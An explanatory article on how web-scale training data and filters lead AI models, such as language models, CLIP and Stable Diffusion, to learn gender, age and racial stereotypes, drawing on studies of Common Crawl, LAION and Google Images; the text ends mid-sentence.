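# Why AI systems trained on web data reproduce stereotypes and unfair treatment, and what responsible design requires

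## How a system learns associations from the web

Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency for a computer system to treat some people or groups worse than others without good reason. It is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). Between 1982 and 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program modelled on its own past admissions, and as many as 60 women and members of ethnic minorities a year lost a place as a result. Most current AI systems also learn patterns from past examples, now largely taken from the public web. A stereotype is a general belief about the members of a social group, applied to individuals because they belong to it. Researchers have found stereotypes or unequal performance in image generators, language models, speech recognition and software that ranks job applicants.

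People disagree about who is responsible when AI systems reproduce stereotypes and unfair treatment. Some hold that a model only reflects society, so society is responsible for its output. Others reply that developers choose what data to train the model on and how to use it. The answer depends partly on what the web contains and what training does with that content.

### What the web contains

Web-scale data means text, images or audio that software collects from the public web in amounts too large for people to check item by item. LAION-400M, for example, is a set of roughly 400 million captioned web images. A common source of text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models released from 2019 to 2023 found that at least 64% were trained on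 filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. That data made up more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

A web crawl is a poor sample of humanity. Common Crawl's software prioritizes addresses close to the densely linked core of the web, so a well-connected site is more likely to be included than an isolated one. Many people have no chance to contribute because they are offline. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's population uses the internet, with 93% online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Usage is 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural areas, and 79% among men and 74% among women. These figures cover everyone who uses the internet, but far fewer people write web pages than read them.

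Language narrows the sample further. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in a July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.3% for Turkish, 0.7% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic, which has several hundred million speakers. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) sorted 30.9 billion documents from two cleaned versions of the crawl by language and region. They found some material on every cultural topic for every large region, but the amounts differed more than a hundredfold. British English had 1.33 billion documents and Chichewa from Malawi had 546. The regional labels are rough because the team inferred them from web addresses and could not tell where an author lived. They could label only about a quarter of the documents.

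In languages with little text online, a few publishers can dominate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual half of the FineWeb collection. The share for Russian is 1.0%, because there is so much other Russian text. AI-generated text can also introduce skew. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds that text written or edited by AI is spreading faster on English-only pages than on pages without English, although detectors work unevenly across languages. Newer models therefore learn partly from the output of older ones, including any skew in it.

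### What filters remove

Developers seldom train on a raw crawl, much of which is spam, pornography or broken text. *FineWeb2* (2025) starts by dropping addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, extracting the text from each page and separating English from other languages with an automatic classifier. Other teams remove near-copies, or pages containing words from a list of toxic terms. The text left after such cleaning is not neutral. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4, an English collection that Google made from a single crawl using such blocklists, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

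"Quality" filters involve a more debatable judgement. A developer picks texts assumed to be good, often Wikipedia, books and news, and trains a classifier to score every web page by its resemblance to them. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the filter behind GPT-3 and found that it favoured writing from cities, larger schools, and areas with better-educated residents and more expensive homes.

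In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to ten filters and 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to identify the owner's occupation and country, then simulated the filtering. When a replica of GPT-3's filter discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed a third of those by home inspectors. When it kept only the top tenth, 38% of pages by news correspondents survived. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language site from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because these pages mixed languages or contained names that the software did not recognise as English. Unexpectedly, the filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores.

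A more careful filter would not settle which text is "good." *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, points out that these quality scores do not correspond to truthfulness or prize-winning writing, and that what counts as better data depends on values. *QuRating* (2024), a study of data selection, treats what makes a fair mix of training text as an open question.

### From prediction to association

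Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict web-scale data. In simplified terms, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word). The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that did come next. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, and repeats the process over an enormous number of passages.

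Suppose that 100 sentences in the data mention a nurse and continue with a pronoun, "she" in 80 of them and "he" in 20. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.50 at that point, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.93 for a near-certain "she" at q = 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the data, and away from both equal treatment and exaggeration.

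The result is an association, a learned tendency to treat two things as going together. A model learns that nurses go with hospitals in the same way, and the loss does not distinguish this kind of knowledge from a stereotype. The association also extends beyond the 100 sentences, because the model uses the same parameters for many words that appear in similar contexts. What it learns about nurses can therefore affect how it handles a new sentence about midwives.

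When a system gives "she" a probability of 0.8 as the pronoun for a nurse, its designers still have to decide how it chooses a word. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, about 80 of 100 nurses will be "she". If it always takes the most likely word, all 100 will be, and the same would happen with a majority of only 51%. Other settings fall between these two. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them, for instance, turns 80% into 94%. Both sharpening the probabilities and always taking the most likely word cause bias amplification, meaning output more skewed than a stated reference, here the training data. Neither requires any code specific to nurses. An engineer may have a good reason to always choose "she", since that matches the original pronoun 80% of the time, while random draws match it only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

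Most systems the public uses also go through post-training, which is meant to make a model helpful and well behaved by training it further on chosen examples and ratings. Post-training can shift the probabilities again, and researchers have traced bias through the stages of training to see how much.

### Measuring an association

Counting co-occurrence, how often two words appear together, is the obvious way to find such patterns in data, but common words appear beside everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency that chance would produce:

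PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ].

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences contain "nurse", 2,000 contain "she" and 80 contain both. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of the sentences, or 20. They appear together four times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. If "he" appears in 3,000 sentences, 20 of them with "nurse", chance predicts 30 shared sentences and the PMI is log₂(20/30) ≈ −0.58. The word "the" might share 60 sentences with "nurse", but if it appears in 6,000 sentences, chance also predicts 60, so the PMI is zero.

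PMI can be misleadingly high for rare words. A word that occurs only once, next to "she", scores 2.32, which is higher than the score for "nurse". Lucy and colleagues used a normalised version, which divides PMI by −log P(x, y) and so cannot exceed 1. They counted a word as typical of an occupation if it scored above 0.1. In the example, "nurse" and "she" score 0.29 on this version.

PMI also reflects only what people write, and people tend to leave out the obvious. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, noted that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it surprises them. Someone who compared only those two phrases would conclude that nursing is a male job.

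The same study helped make learned stereotypes a research subject. It examined word embeddings, an earlier technique that represents each word as a list of numbers and places words used in similar contexts close together. Because the technique draws on all of a word's contexts, it placed "nurse" nearer to female words despite the phrase counts. Bolukbasi and colleagues took an embedding trained on Google News, generated 150 analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y", and showed each to ten American raters. At least half of the raters judged 29 of the analogies to be gender stereotypes, including the one pairing "surgeon" with "nurse". The pattern appeared even though the training text was professional journalism, and an embedding trained on a web crawl ranked occupations by gender in much the same way.

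Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts, replacing reaction times with distances between words in a web-trained embedding. They reproduced the known human results. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European-American names were closer than African-American ones. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a later proof that their test systematically overestimates bias, so these effects may be smaller than reported. For 50 occupations, closeness to feminine words also predicted the actual percentage of American workers who were women, a finding that is harder to attribute to prejudice in the text.

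In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post for the Princeton research centre CITP, Narayanan argued that a model learns prejudices, facts about the world and harmless associations through the same process, and that an algorithm has no good way to tell them apart. He thought removing them damages meaning, so designers should control how a system acts on what it has learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues had instead proposed a geometric correction that removes gender from words such as "nurse" but leaves it in words such as "queen". In a comment on Narayanan's post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III doubted that gender was part of the meaning of "doctor" or "nurse".

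### Four sources of unfairness, two kinds of harm

An unfair result can come from data that misrepresents the world. Examples include the "male nurse" count and a collection of Uyghur pages in which more than one in six comes from state media. Better sampling can help in such cases.

A model can learn unjust patterns from accurate data. If 80% of nurses in a country are women because schools and employers steered men elsewhere, a model that estimates a 0.8 probability that a nurse there is a woman is correct. Its accuracy does not settle whether it should act on that estimate.

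A group may also suffer because the data contain too few examples of it, even if nothing in them demeans it. Training usually minimises the average error across all examples. Suppose that speakers of a dialect supply 1% of the recordings and the system makes errors on them at the same rate as on everyone else. Halving their errors would lower the average by only 0.5%, and reducing everyone else's errors by about 0.5% would lower it just as much.

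The remaining source of bias is a developer's choice of label, filter or objective. The label is the quantity that a system learns to predict. One widely used American health program predicted patients' costs to estimate their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so fewer of them qualified for extra care. Changing the label almost doubled the number of Black patients selected. This bias could have occurred even if the cost records were perfectly accurate. Quality filters and the rule of always picking the most likely word are other examples of such choices.

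The damage takes two forms. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for example by demeaning it or leaving it out. Allocative harm comes from giving a group fewer jobs, loans, services or other goods. A story generator that makes every nurse a woman does representational harm, even if no reader loses money by it. The health program did allocative harm without portraying anyone. One can lead to the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a web search for a computer science student at a university whose student pages are identical except for the names. An embedding that places "John" nearer to programming than "Mary" could rank John's page above hers. If an employer were searching to fill a job, Mary could lose her chance at it.

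## Women shown as younger than men: how online pictures depart from the census

An AI model trained on web data can reflect society accurately only if the web does. This is hard to check for most stereotypes, because there is no agreed measure of how warm or competent a group is. Age is easier to check because it can be measured objectively, and governments publish the ages of working men and women. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models, with American employment data. Women appeared younger than men throughout, although working women in the United States are about as old as working men.

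### How the study measured age and gender

The team took 3,495 names for kinds of people, including occupations such as "doctor" and social roles such as "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words. Other researchers have used the same categories to audit LAION-400M. In August 2020 the team searched Google Images for each name, using new accounts so that no search history could affect the results, and kept the top 100 images. Software cut out the faces, and three American online workers chose a gender and one of seven age bands, from 0–11 to 75 and over, for each face. The team used the majority choice for gender and averaged the three age judgements.

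These ages and genders are the workers' perceptions. A woman in make-up may look younger than she is, and the workers may hold the stereotype under study. Guilbeault and colleagues tested the workers on faces of known age and found no bias by gender. They also used existing collections of celebrity photographs, where the person's date of birth and the date of the photograph give their real age.

| Pictures | Source of the ages | How much younger women were |
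|---|---|---|
| Google Images, 3,434 categories | Workers' judgements | 0.37 of an age band |
| Google Images, with "female" or "male" added to the search | Workers' judgements | 0.29 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, 1,251 categories | Workers' judgements | 0.71 of an age band |
| Celebrities on IMDb, the film and television database | Birth and photo dates | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Birth and photo dates | 3.3 years |
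| Celebrities in Google Images | Birth and photo dates | 5.4 years |
| UTK, a set of web faces for training software | Software, with human checks | 5.1 years |

The bands differ in width, so 0.37 of a band is not a fixed number of years. Between the 25–34 and 35–54 bands, whose midpoints are 15 years apart, it would be about five and a half years. That is close to most of the celebrity figures, so the workers' prejudices are unlikely to have produced the gap.

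### Comparing the pictures with the workforce

The median age in the American labour force in 2023 was 41.7 for men and 41.4 for women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Median age of the labor force, by sex, race, and ethnicity* (2024). Ten years earlier, the women's median was slightly higher than the men's. Guilbeault and colleagues call their reference figures census data, but the BLS bases its employment profiles by sex and age on a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau conducts.

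The team matched 867 of its categories to official occupations. It could not compare men's and women's ages within each occupation because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* gives only a combined median for both sexes. Instead, it grouped the occupations into five industries: management, sales, services, natural resources and construction, and production and transportation. In Google Images, men looked older than women in all five. In the official data for 2019 to 2023, women were older than men every year in sales, services and production, and in two of the years in natural resources.

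The five averages weight every occupation in an industry equally, so a rare job counts as much as a common one, whereas the official medians depend on how many people do each job. The averages can also hide differences between professions. In some, women really are younger than men. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Diversity in Medicine* (2019) reports that in 2018 men were 79.3% of White doctors aged 65 and over, while women were 50.6% of those aged 34 or younger. Search results with grey-haired male doctors and younger female ones would partly match the profession.

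Management is similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 24.5% of employed men aged 65 and over worked in management, business or finance in 2024, compared with 17.3% of employed women that age. Among workers aged 25 to 34, the share was higher for women. Google Images therefore exaggerated a real difference in management, but reversed the real order in sales, services and production.

Guilbeault and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that the age gap is starkest in occupations with high status and earnings. They asked 1,002 Americans to rate the status of the 867 occupations, and found that men were more likely to look older than women in pictures of higher-rated jobs, but the correlation was only 0.08 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.11 for both a separate prestige scale and median earnings, and 0.04 for the pay gap between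 men and women in the same job. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation between jobs, so status is a poor guide to how any particular job will look in a search.

### The same pattern in text

The team also examined text, where make-up and photo filters cannot explain an age gap. It focused on GPT-2 Large, a model that OpenAI trained mainly on Reddit and the web pages its users link to. The researchers wrote 50 sentences about males and 50 matching ones about females, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl". They then measured which set each of the 3,495 categories was closer to in the model's numerical representation of language. They did the same with sentences about youth and old age, giving each category a gender score and an age score.

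The correlation between the two scores was 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were towards the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" was towards the old, male end. Eight other models, including GPT-4, showed similar patterns.

Unlike the comparison of faces, the text analysis shows that roles associated with women are also associated with youth. It does not show that text portrays a female surgeon as younger than a male one. The closest equivalent in official data is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age, which was −0.05 across 594 occupations in 2023, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Text therefore departs from the workforce too, although many of the 3,495 categories are not jobs. The word list for old age may add to the effect in some of the simpler models, because it included "senior", which also refers to rank.

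*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, compared pictures with text, looking only at gender. It scored each category from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male), once using faces in Google Images and once using a word embedding of Google News. The two measures broadly agreed on which categories were male or female, but the pictures were more extreme in both directions. The pictures also skewed more male overall, with an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for text.

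A score of 0.14 for pictures means that 57% of the faces were male. The text scores do not convert into percentages, because the team stretched them to fill the scale. Before this stretching, "chairwoman", the most female category, scored only −0.42. The size of the difference between pictures and text therefore depends partly on the rescaling, although the team reports that other rescaling methods gave the same overall result.

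For 685 occupations, the team could also compare pictures and news text with employment data, which averaged 0.08, or 54% men. Pictures overstated the share of men, at 0.15 or 57.5%, while news text understated it, at zero or 50%. Pictures are probably more gendered partly because a writer can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's sex, while a photographer usually cannot. Whether web data overstates the share of men in these jobs therefore depends on which part of the web a developer collects.

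### Effects on people who search for pictures

The 2024 study included an experiment with 423 Americans. Each participant used Google to look up 22 occupations from a list of 54. One group searched for pictures, another searched for descriptions in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

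The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of the news group or the control group. The news group's ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's. The effect was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the news group and −0.62 in the picture group.

Participants also took an implicit association test, the kind of reaction-time test that Caliskan and colleagues adapted for word embeddings. The picture group linked men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the controls did, both at the time and three days later. But its results did not differ significantly from the news group's, and Guilbeault and colleagues treat the reaction-time results as only suggestive.

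In 2023 the team ran a similar experiment about age, with 459 participants. One group uploaded a picture for each occupation and then estimated the average age of people in it. The control group made the same estimates after searching for unrelated pictures. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. One of the experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) treats this figure as the effect of searching Google Images.

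That reading is too strong because participants chose their own pictures, even though the researchers assigned them to groups at random. Someone who already thought of a job as young may have been more likely to pick a woman. Much of the gap also existed in the control group, which saw no pictures of workers. When control participants thought a job was mostly female, they estimated its workers to be 2.15 years younger than when they thought it was mostly male, after the researchers adjusted for differences between jobs and participants. In the picture group, this gap was 0.84 years wider. That difference is a better estimate of what the pictures added, though it still compares pictures that people chose with beliefs that the controls reported.

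The evidence on hiring is less direct. Control participants recommended older recruits for jobs they associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations, but this describes opinions they already held. Neither experiment observed real hiring decisions.

### Résumés written and scored by ChatGPT

Guilbeault and colleagues next examined whether a chatbot would reproduce the age gap. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write résumés for the same 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. They made 20 requests for each combination of name and occupation, which produced 34,560 résumés. This kind of experiment, called a swap test, changes only the sign of group membership, here the name, and compares the system's answers.

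Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. Women were still 1.3 years younger than men when the researchers gave no name and asked ChatGPT to state a gender itself, so the names alone were not responsible for the age gap.

The team then asked ChatGPT to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years, that adds up to 1.2 points, a small difference that could still matter when an employer ranks candidates with similar scores. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* mentions young women's advantage but also reports that women's résumés received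 lower scores, which oversimplifies the results.

The résumés in the scoring stage differed in their dates and work histories as well as their names, so this stage was not a swap test. It cannot show whether ChatGPT would score the same résumé differently under another name, which is what studies of résumé screening by language models test.

### Possible causes and remaining doubts

Some of the gap probably comes from the entertainment industry. The ages in the celebrity photographs are real, so IMDb may accurately represent the people who become famous but not working women. Search engines may widen the gap, since Guilbeault told Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) that Google tries to show people what they are most likely to click on, which amplifies whatever most users prefer. Individual choices matter too, because personal blogs were the most common source of the Google pictures. Another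 possible cause is that men write more of the text on Reddit and Wikipedia. The team has not separated these causes.

One expert who commented for Science Media Centre Spain raised this gap in the explanation and noted that both the employment data and the participants were American. The paper leaves the causes for future research. Repeating the Google searches from other countries gave the same result, but without local employment data this cannot show how far the pictures depart from each country's workforce. Another commentator, Marian Blanco Ruiz, objected that tools for measuring bias have their own biases, and wanted qualitative work that also considered race and class. No journal appears to have published a formal critique.

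The Google pictures date from 2020 and GPT-2 from 2019, which is old by the standards of AI. Mother Jones found that by 2025, searches for many occupations returned roughly equal numbers of men and women, so the 2024 study's figures on gender balance may be out of date for some jobs. The women in the 2025 results still tended to look younger than the men.

More recent work has found other gender associations in newer models. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) collected 11.3 million Google images and studied 12 language models, including frontier systems. They did not repeat the age test, but found that abstract words are more strongly associated with men. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. One reason may be that image searches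 for abstract ideas return more pictures of people, and those people are more often men.

Safeguards against sexism may miss bias that combines gender with age. *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias* (Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots were often cautious about gender but less so about old age. Guilbeault argued in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) that filters for stereotypical material miss combinations of gender and age. Image generators show the age gap too. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found signs of ageing in 15.6% of the women and 29.8% of the men in pictures of professionals from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram.

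## From LAION-400M to Stable Diffusion: how captioned web pictures become stereotyped portraits

To find out whether an image generator learned its stereotypes from the web, researchers need access to the model and its training data. Most companies keep their data secret, but LAION, a nonprofit founded in 2021 by the German high school teacher Christoph Schuhmann, publishes its datasets. It released LAION-400M that year and later the much larger LAION-5B. Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on parts of LAION-5B. Researchers can therefore compare the pictures Stable Diffusion generates with those it was trained on.

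### How LAION built its datasets

LAION took pictures from pages in Common Crawl, along with their alt text, the descriptions that pages supply for screen readers. Website owners often write alt text to attract search engines, so many descriptions do not match their pictures. LAION used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, to remove poor matches.

CLIP turns any picture or text into a vector, a list of numbers. Its training raises the similarity between a picture's vector and that of its own caption, and lowers the similarity between mismatched pairs. The measure is cosine similarity,

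cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For LAION-400M, LAION discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, which left about 414 million. For the English part of LAION-5B, it lowered the threshold to 0.28.

The first audit, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), appeared within weeks and reported that LAION's search page returned pornography for ordinary words such as "Aunty", "Asian" and "Latina". The search page relied on CLIP, so the fault might have been in the search rather than the data, and the team checked by counting words in the dataset. Of the 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 34% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. The figure was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "Nun". The list of terms was crude, since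 it included "hot" and "adult", but LAION had put the share of such material in the whole dataset below 1%.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran hate speech detection software on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in LAION-5B, although below 1% of captions in both datasets. Some developers had hoped that larger datasets would dilute bad material. The team suggests LAION-5B's looser CLIP threshold as one possible reason for the higher rate.

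*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on these two datasets. The researchers gave each model a standard set of face photographs and a list of labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces was 0.22 for the model trained on LAION-400M and 0.65 for the one trained on the larger dataset. For Black women's faces, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Each face's scores add up to 1, so they depend on the labels offered, but both models had the same list.

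### Labelling 200 million people

These audits used captions, searches or small sets of faces. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to label every visible person in the dataset. LAION distributes web addresses, not pictures, and some had stopped working, but the team had 91% of the picture-caption pairs from a 2022 download. Detection software drew about 277 million boxes around people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

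To label gender, the team first used three vision-language models to sort 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". It then trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (two out of three was enough for some of the "mixed" ones) and used it to label the full dataset. This classifier matched 97% of the labels in a held-out test set, and 95% and 90% of the labels in two existing collections. Two people who checked 648 pictures found no case where it confused a man with a woman, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when they thought the person was too hidden to tell.

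Such guesses could inflate the count of men. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four picture-reading models on images of workers whose gender was not visible. When the models had to answer "male" or "female", each labelled at least 88% of hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Two of these models belong to the same families as those Girrbach and colleagues used. The option to answer "unclear" should limit this problem but may not remove it.

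About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear, so men made up roughly 55% of the people with a definite label. Only 17% of the pictures showed both men and women. Since a caption describes a whole picture, most captions of people accompany pictures of only one gender, which makes gender associations easy for a model to learn.

The labels for race and ethnicity are less certain. The classifier agreed with the human checkers at 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checkers agreed with each other at only 0.65, so much of the uncertainty comes from the task itself. The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" and about 28% White, four times as many as Black, the next largest group.

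The team then collected every picture whose caption contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with those in the whole dataset. The table shows the change in each group's share.

| Group | Change in share when the caption contains a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
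| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that Middle Eastern people had about three times their usual share. These are relative changes, so a large change for a small group may involve fewer pictures than a modest change for White people. The comparison is with the rest of the dataset, not with crime statistics, and a crime word in a caption does not mean that the person pictured is a suspect. But a model trained on these pictures and captions can still learn to associate the words with the group.

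Other associations were less hostile but just as stereotyped. Girrbach and colleagues generated a description of each person and used pointwise mutual information to find each group's most distinctive topics. The topics for Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. Those for White men included ice hockey, ageing and management, and those for White women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers.

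LAION-5B has a similar make-up. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, studied 79,902 faces from the version LAION released in 2024, after researchers found images of child sexual abuse in the original. At least half of the faces were White. Women were over-represented among younger faces and men among older ones, as in the Google Images that Guilbeault and colleagues studied. Men were the majority overall, but the size of that majority depended heavily on the classifier. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% male.

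### What automatic filters drop

To build LAION-5B, LAION started with about 50 billion pairs, and the CLIP filter removed almost nine in ten. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) tested what such a filter removes. The study took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another collection from Common Crawl, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores.

In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, male faces outnumbered female ones by 42% before filtering and 64% afterwards, so their share rose from about 59% to 62%. Female faces were more common and more likely to pass the filter among people under 20, while male faces were at older ages. The filter also removed captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people at higher rates than captions mentioning other groups. It kept 48% of English captions, a larger share than for any other common language,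 as expected of a model trained on English.

The filter sometimes favoured minority groups over the majority. When Hong and colleagues grouped faces by their similarity to photographs of people of known race, the Black group was the most likely to pass, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups. They warn that different pass rates do not prove that CLIP excludes people because of who they are, since some groups may, for example, appear more often on websites with careful alt text.

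Some evidence suggests that CLIP's own associations affect the scores. Captions containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" passed more often when they mentioned women. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) acknowledges a related danger, which is that a model selecting its own training data tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned.

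LAION picked its threshold to improve performance on standard tests, but a model can score higher on such tests while getting worse in ways they don't measure. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on open training data, cites a 2024 experiment by Pouget and colleagues in which keeping only English captions raised a model's scores on tests centred on the West but worsened its understanding of other cultures and its performance for poorer groups.

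Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that had scored well on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that rates how attractive a picture is. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compares about 1.2 billion pictures that the predictor rated 4.5 or higher with the roughly 625,000 of them rated at least 6.5, a subset researchers often use to refine image generators.

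The top set over-represented captions mentioning women and under-represented those mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. It had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women" and nine with "transgender". The predictor also scored a New York museum's 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and gave none of them a 6.5. Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's training scores mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

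The predictor may favor some groups only indirectly. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested it and three other scoring models, and argues that they reward a picture's fidelity rather than the group it shows. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the predictor measures photorealism more than beauty. Filtering by these scores can still remove pictures of a group if photographs of that group tend to be less polished.

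The CLIP filter increased the male majority among faces, while the aesthetic filter favoured captions about women. The net effect on Stable Diffusion's training data is therefore hard to predict from either filter alone.

### Testing the transfer from data to models

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test how closely a model's gender associations follow its data. They took most of their categories from the list of 3,488 kinds of people that Guilbeault and colleagues had used for Google Images, and added words for traits such as appearance from another list. For each category, they found all the captions containing the word and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. They measured the data's skew as the share of these pictures that showed women. They ignored categories with fewer than 100 captions.

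For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, they measured whether a word's vector was closer to pictures of women or of men. For a category *c*, a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men, the score is

d(c) = [mean cos(x, c) for x in F − mean cos(y, c) for y in M] / s,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the similarities across all the pictures. If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.25 with pictures of women and 0.22 with pictures of men, and the standard deviation were 0.02, its score would be 1.5. A positive score means that the model associates the word with women.

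Image generators require a different measure because they produce pictures instead of scores. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and Stable Diffusion learns to predict the noise using the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, following the user's prompt. A prompt such as "A picture of a nurse" does not specify a gender, but the generated face usually looks male or female, depending on what the model learned from similar captions. Girrbach and colleagues used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 742,000 pictures, 100 per version for each of 3,710 categories, and calculated the share of women.

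They then fitted a straight line between the skew in the data and the skew in each model. R² is the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for. For CLIP, it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women the test used. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. R² here is the square of the correlation, which was 0.80 for Stable Diffusion.

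The result suggests that training data is a likely cause, but it is only a correlation because nobody changed the data, retrained a model and checked whether its associations changed. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M, and the team assumed that the two datasets were similar. The figures cover only gender. Results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who were not White.

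R² also doesn't measure whether a model exaggerates the imbalances in its data. If a generator turned every 60% majority in its data into 70% and every 70% majority into 90%, it would double each majority's distance from 50%, but the points would still lie exactly on a straight line and R² would be 1.

### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its data?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the size of the skew directly. They generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and looked up training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. Their measure of bias amplification is

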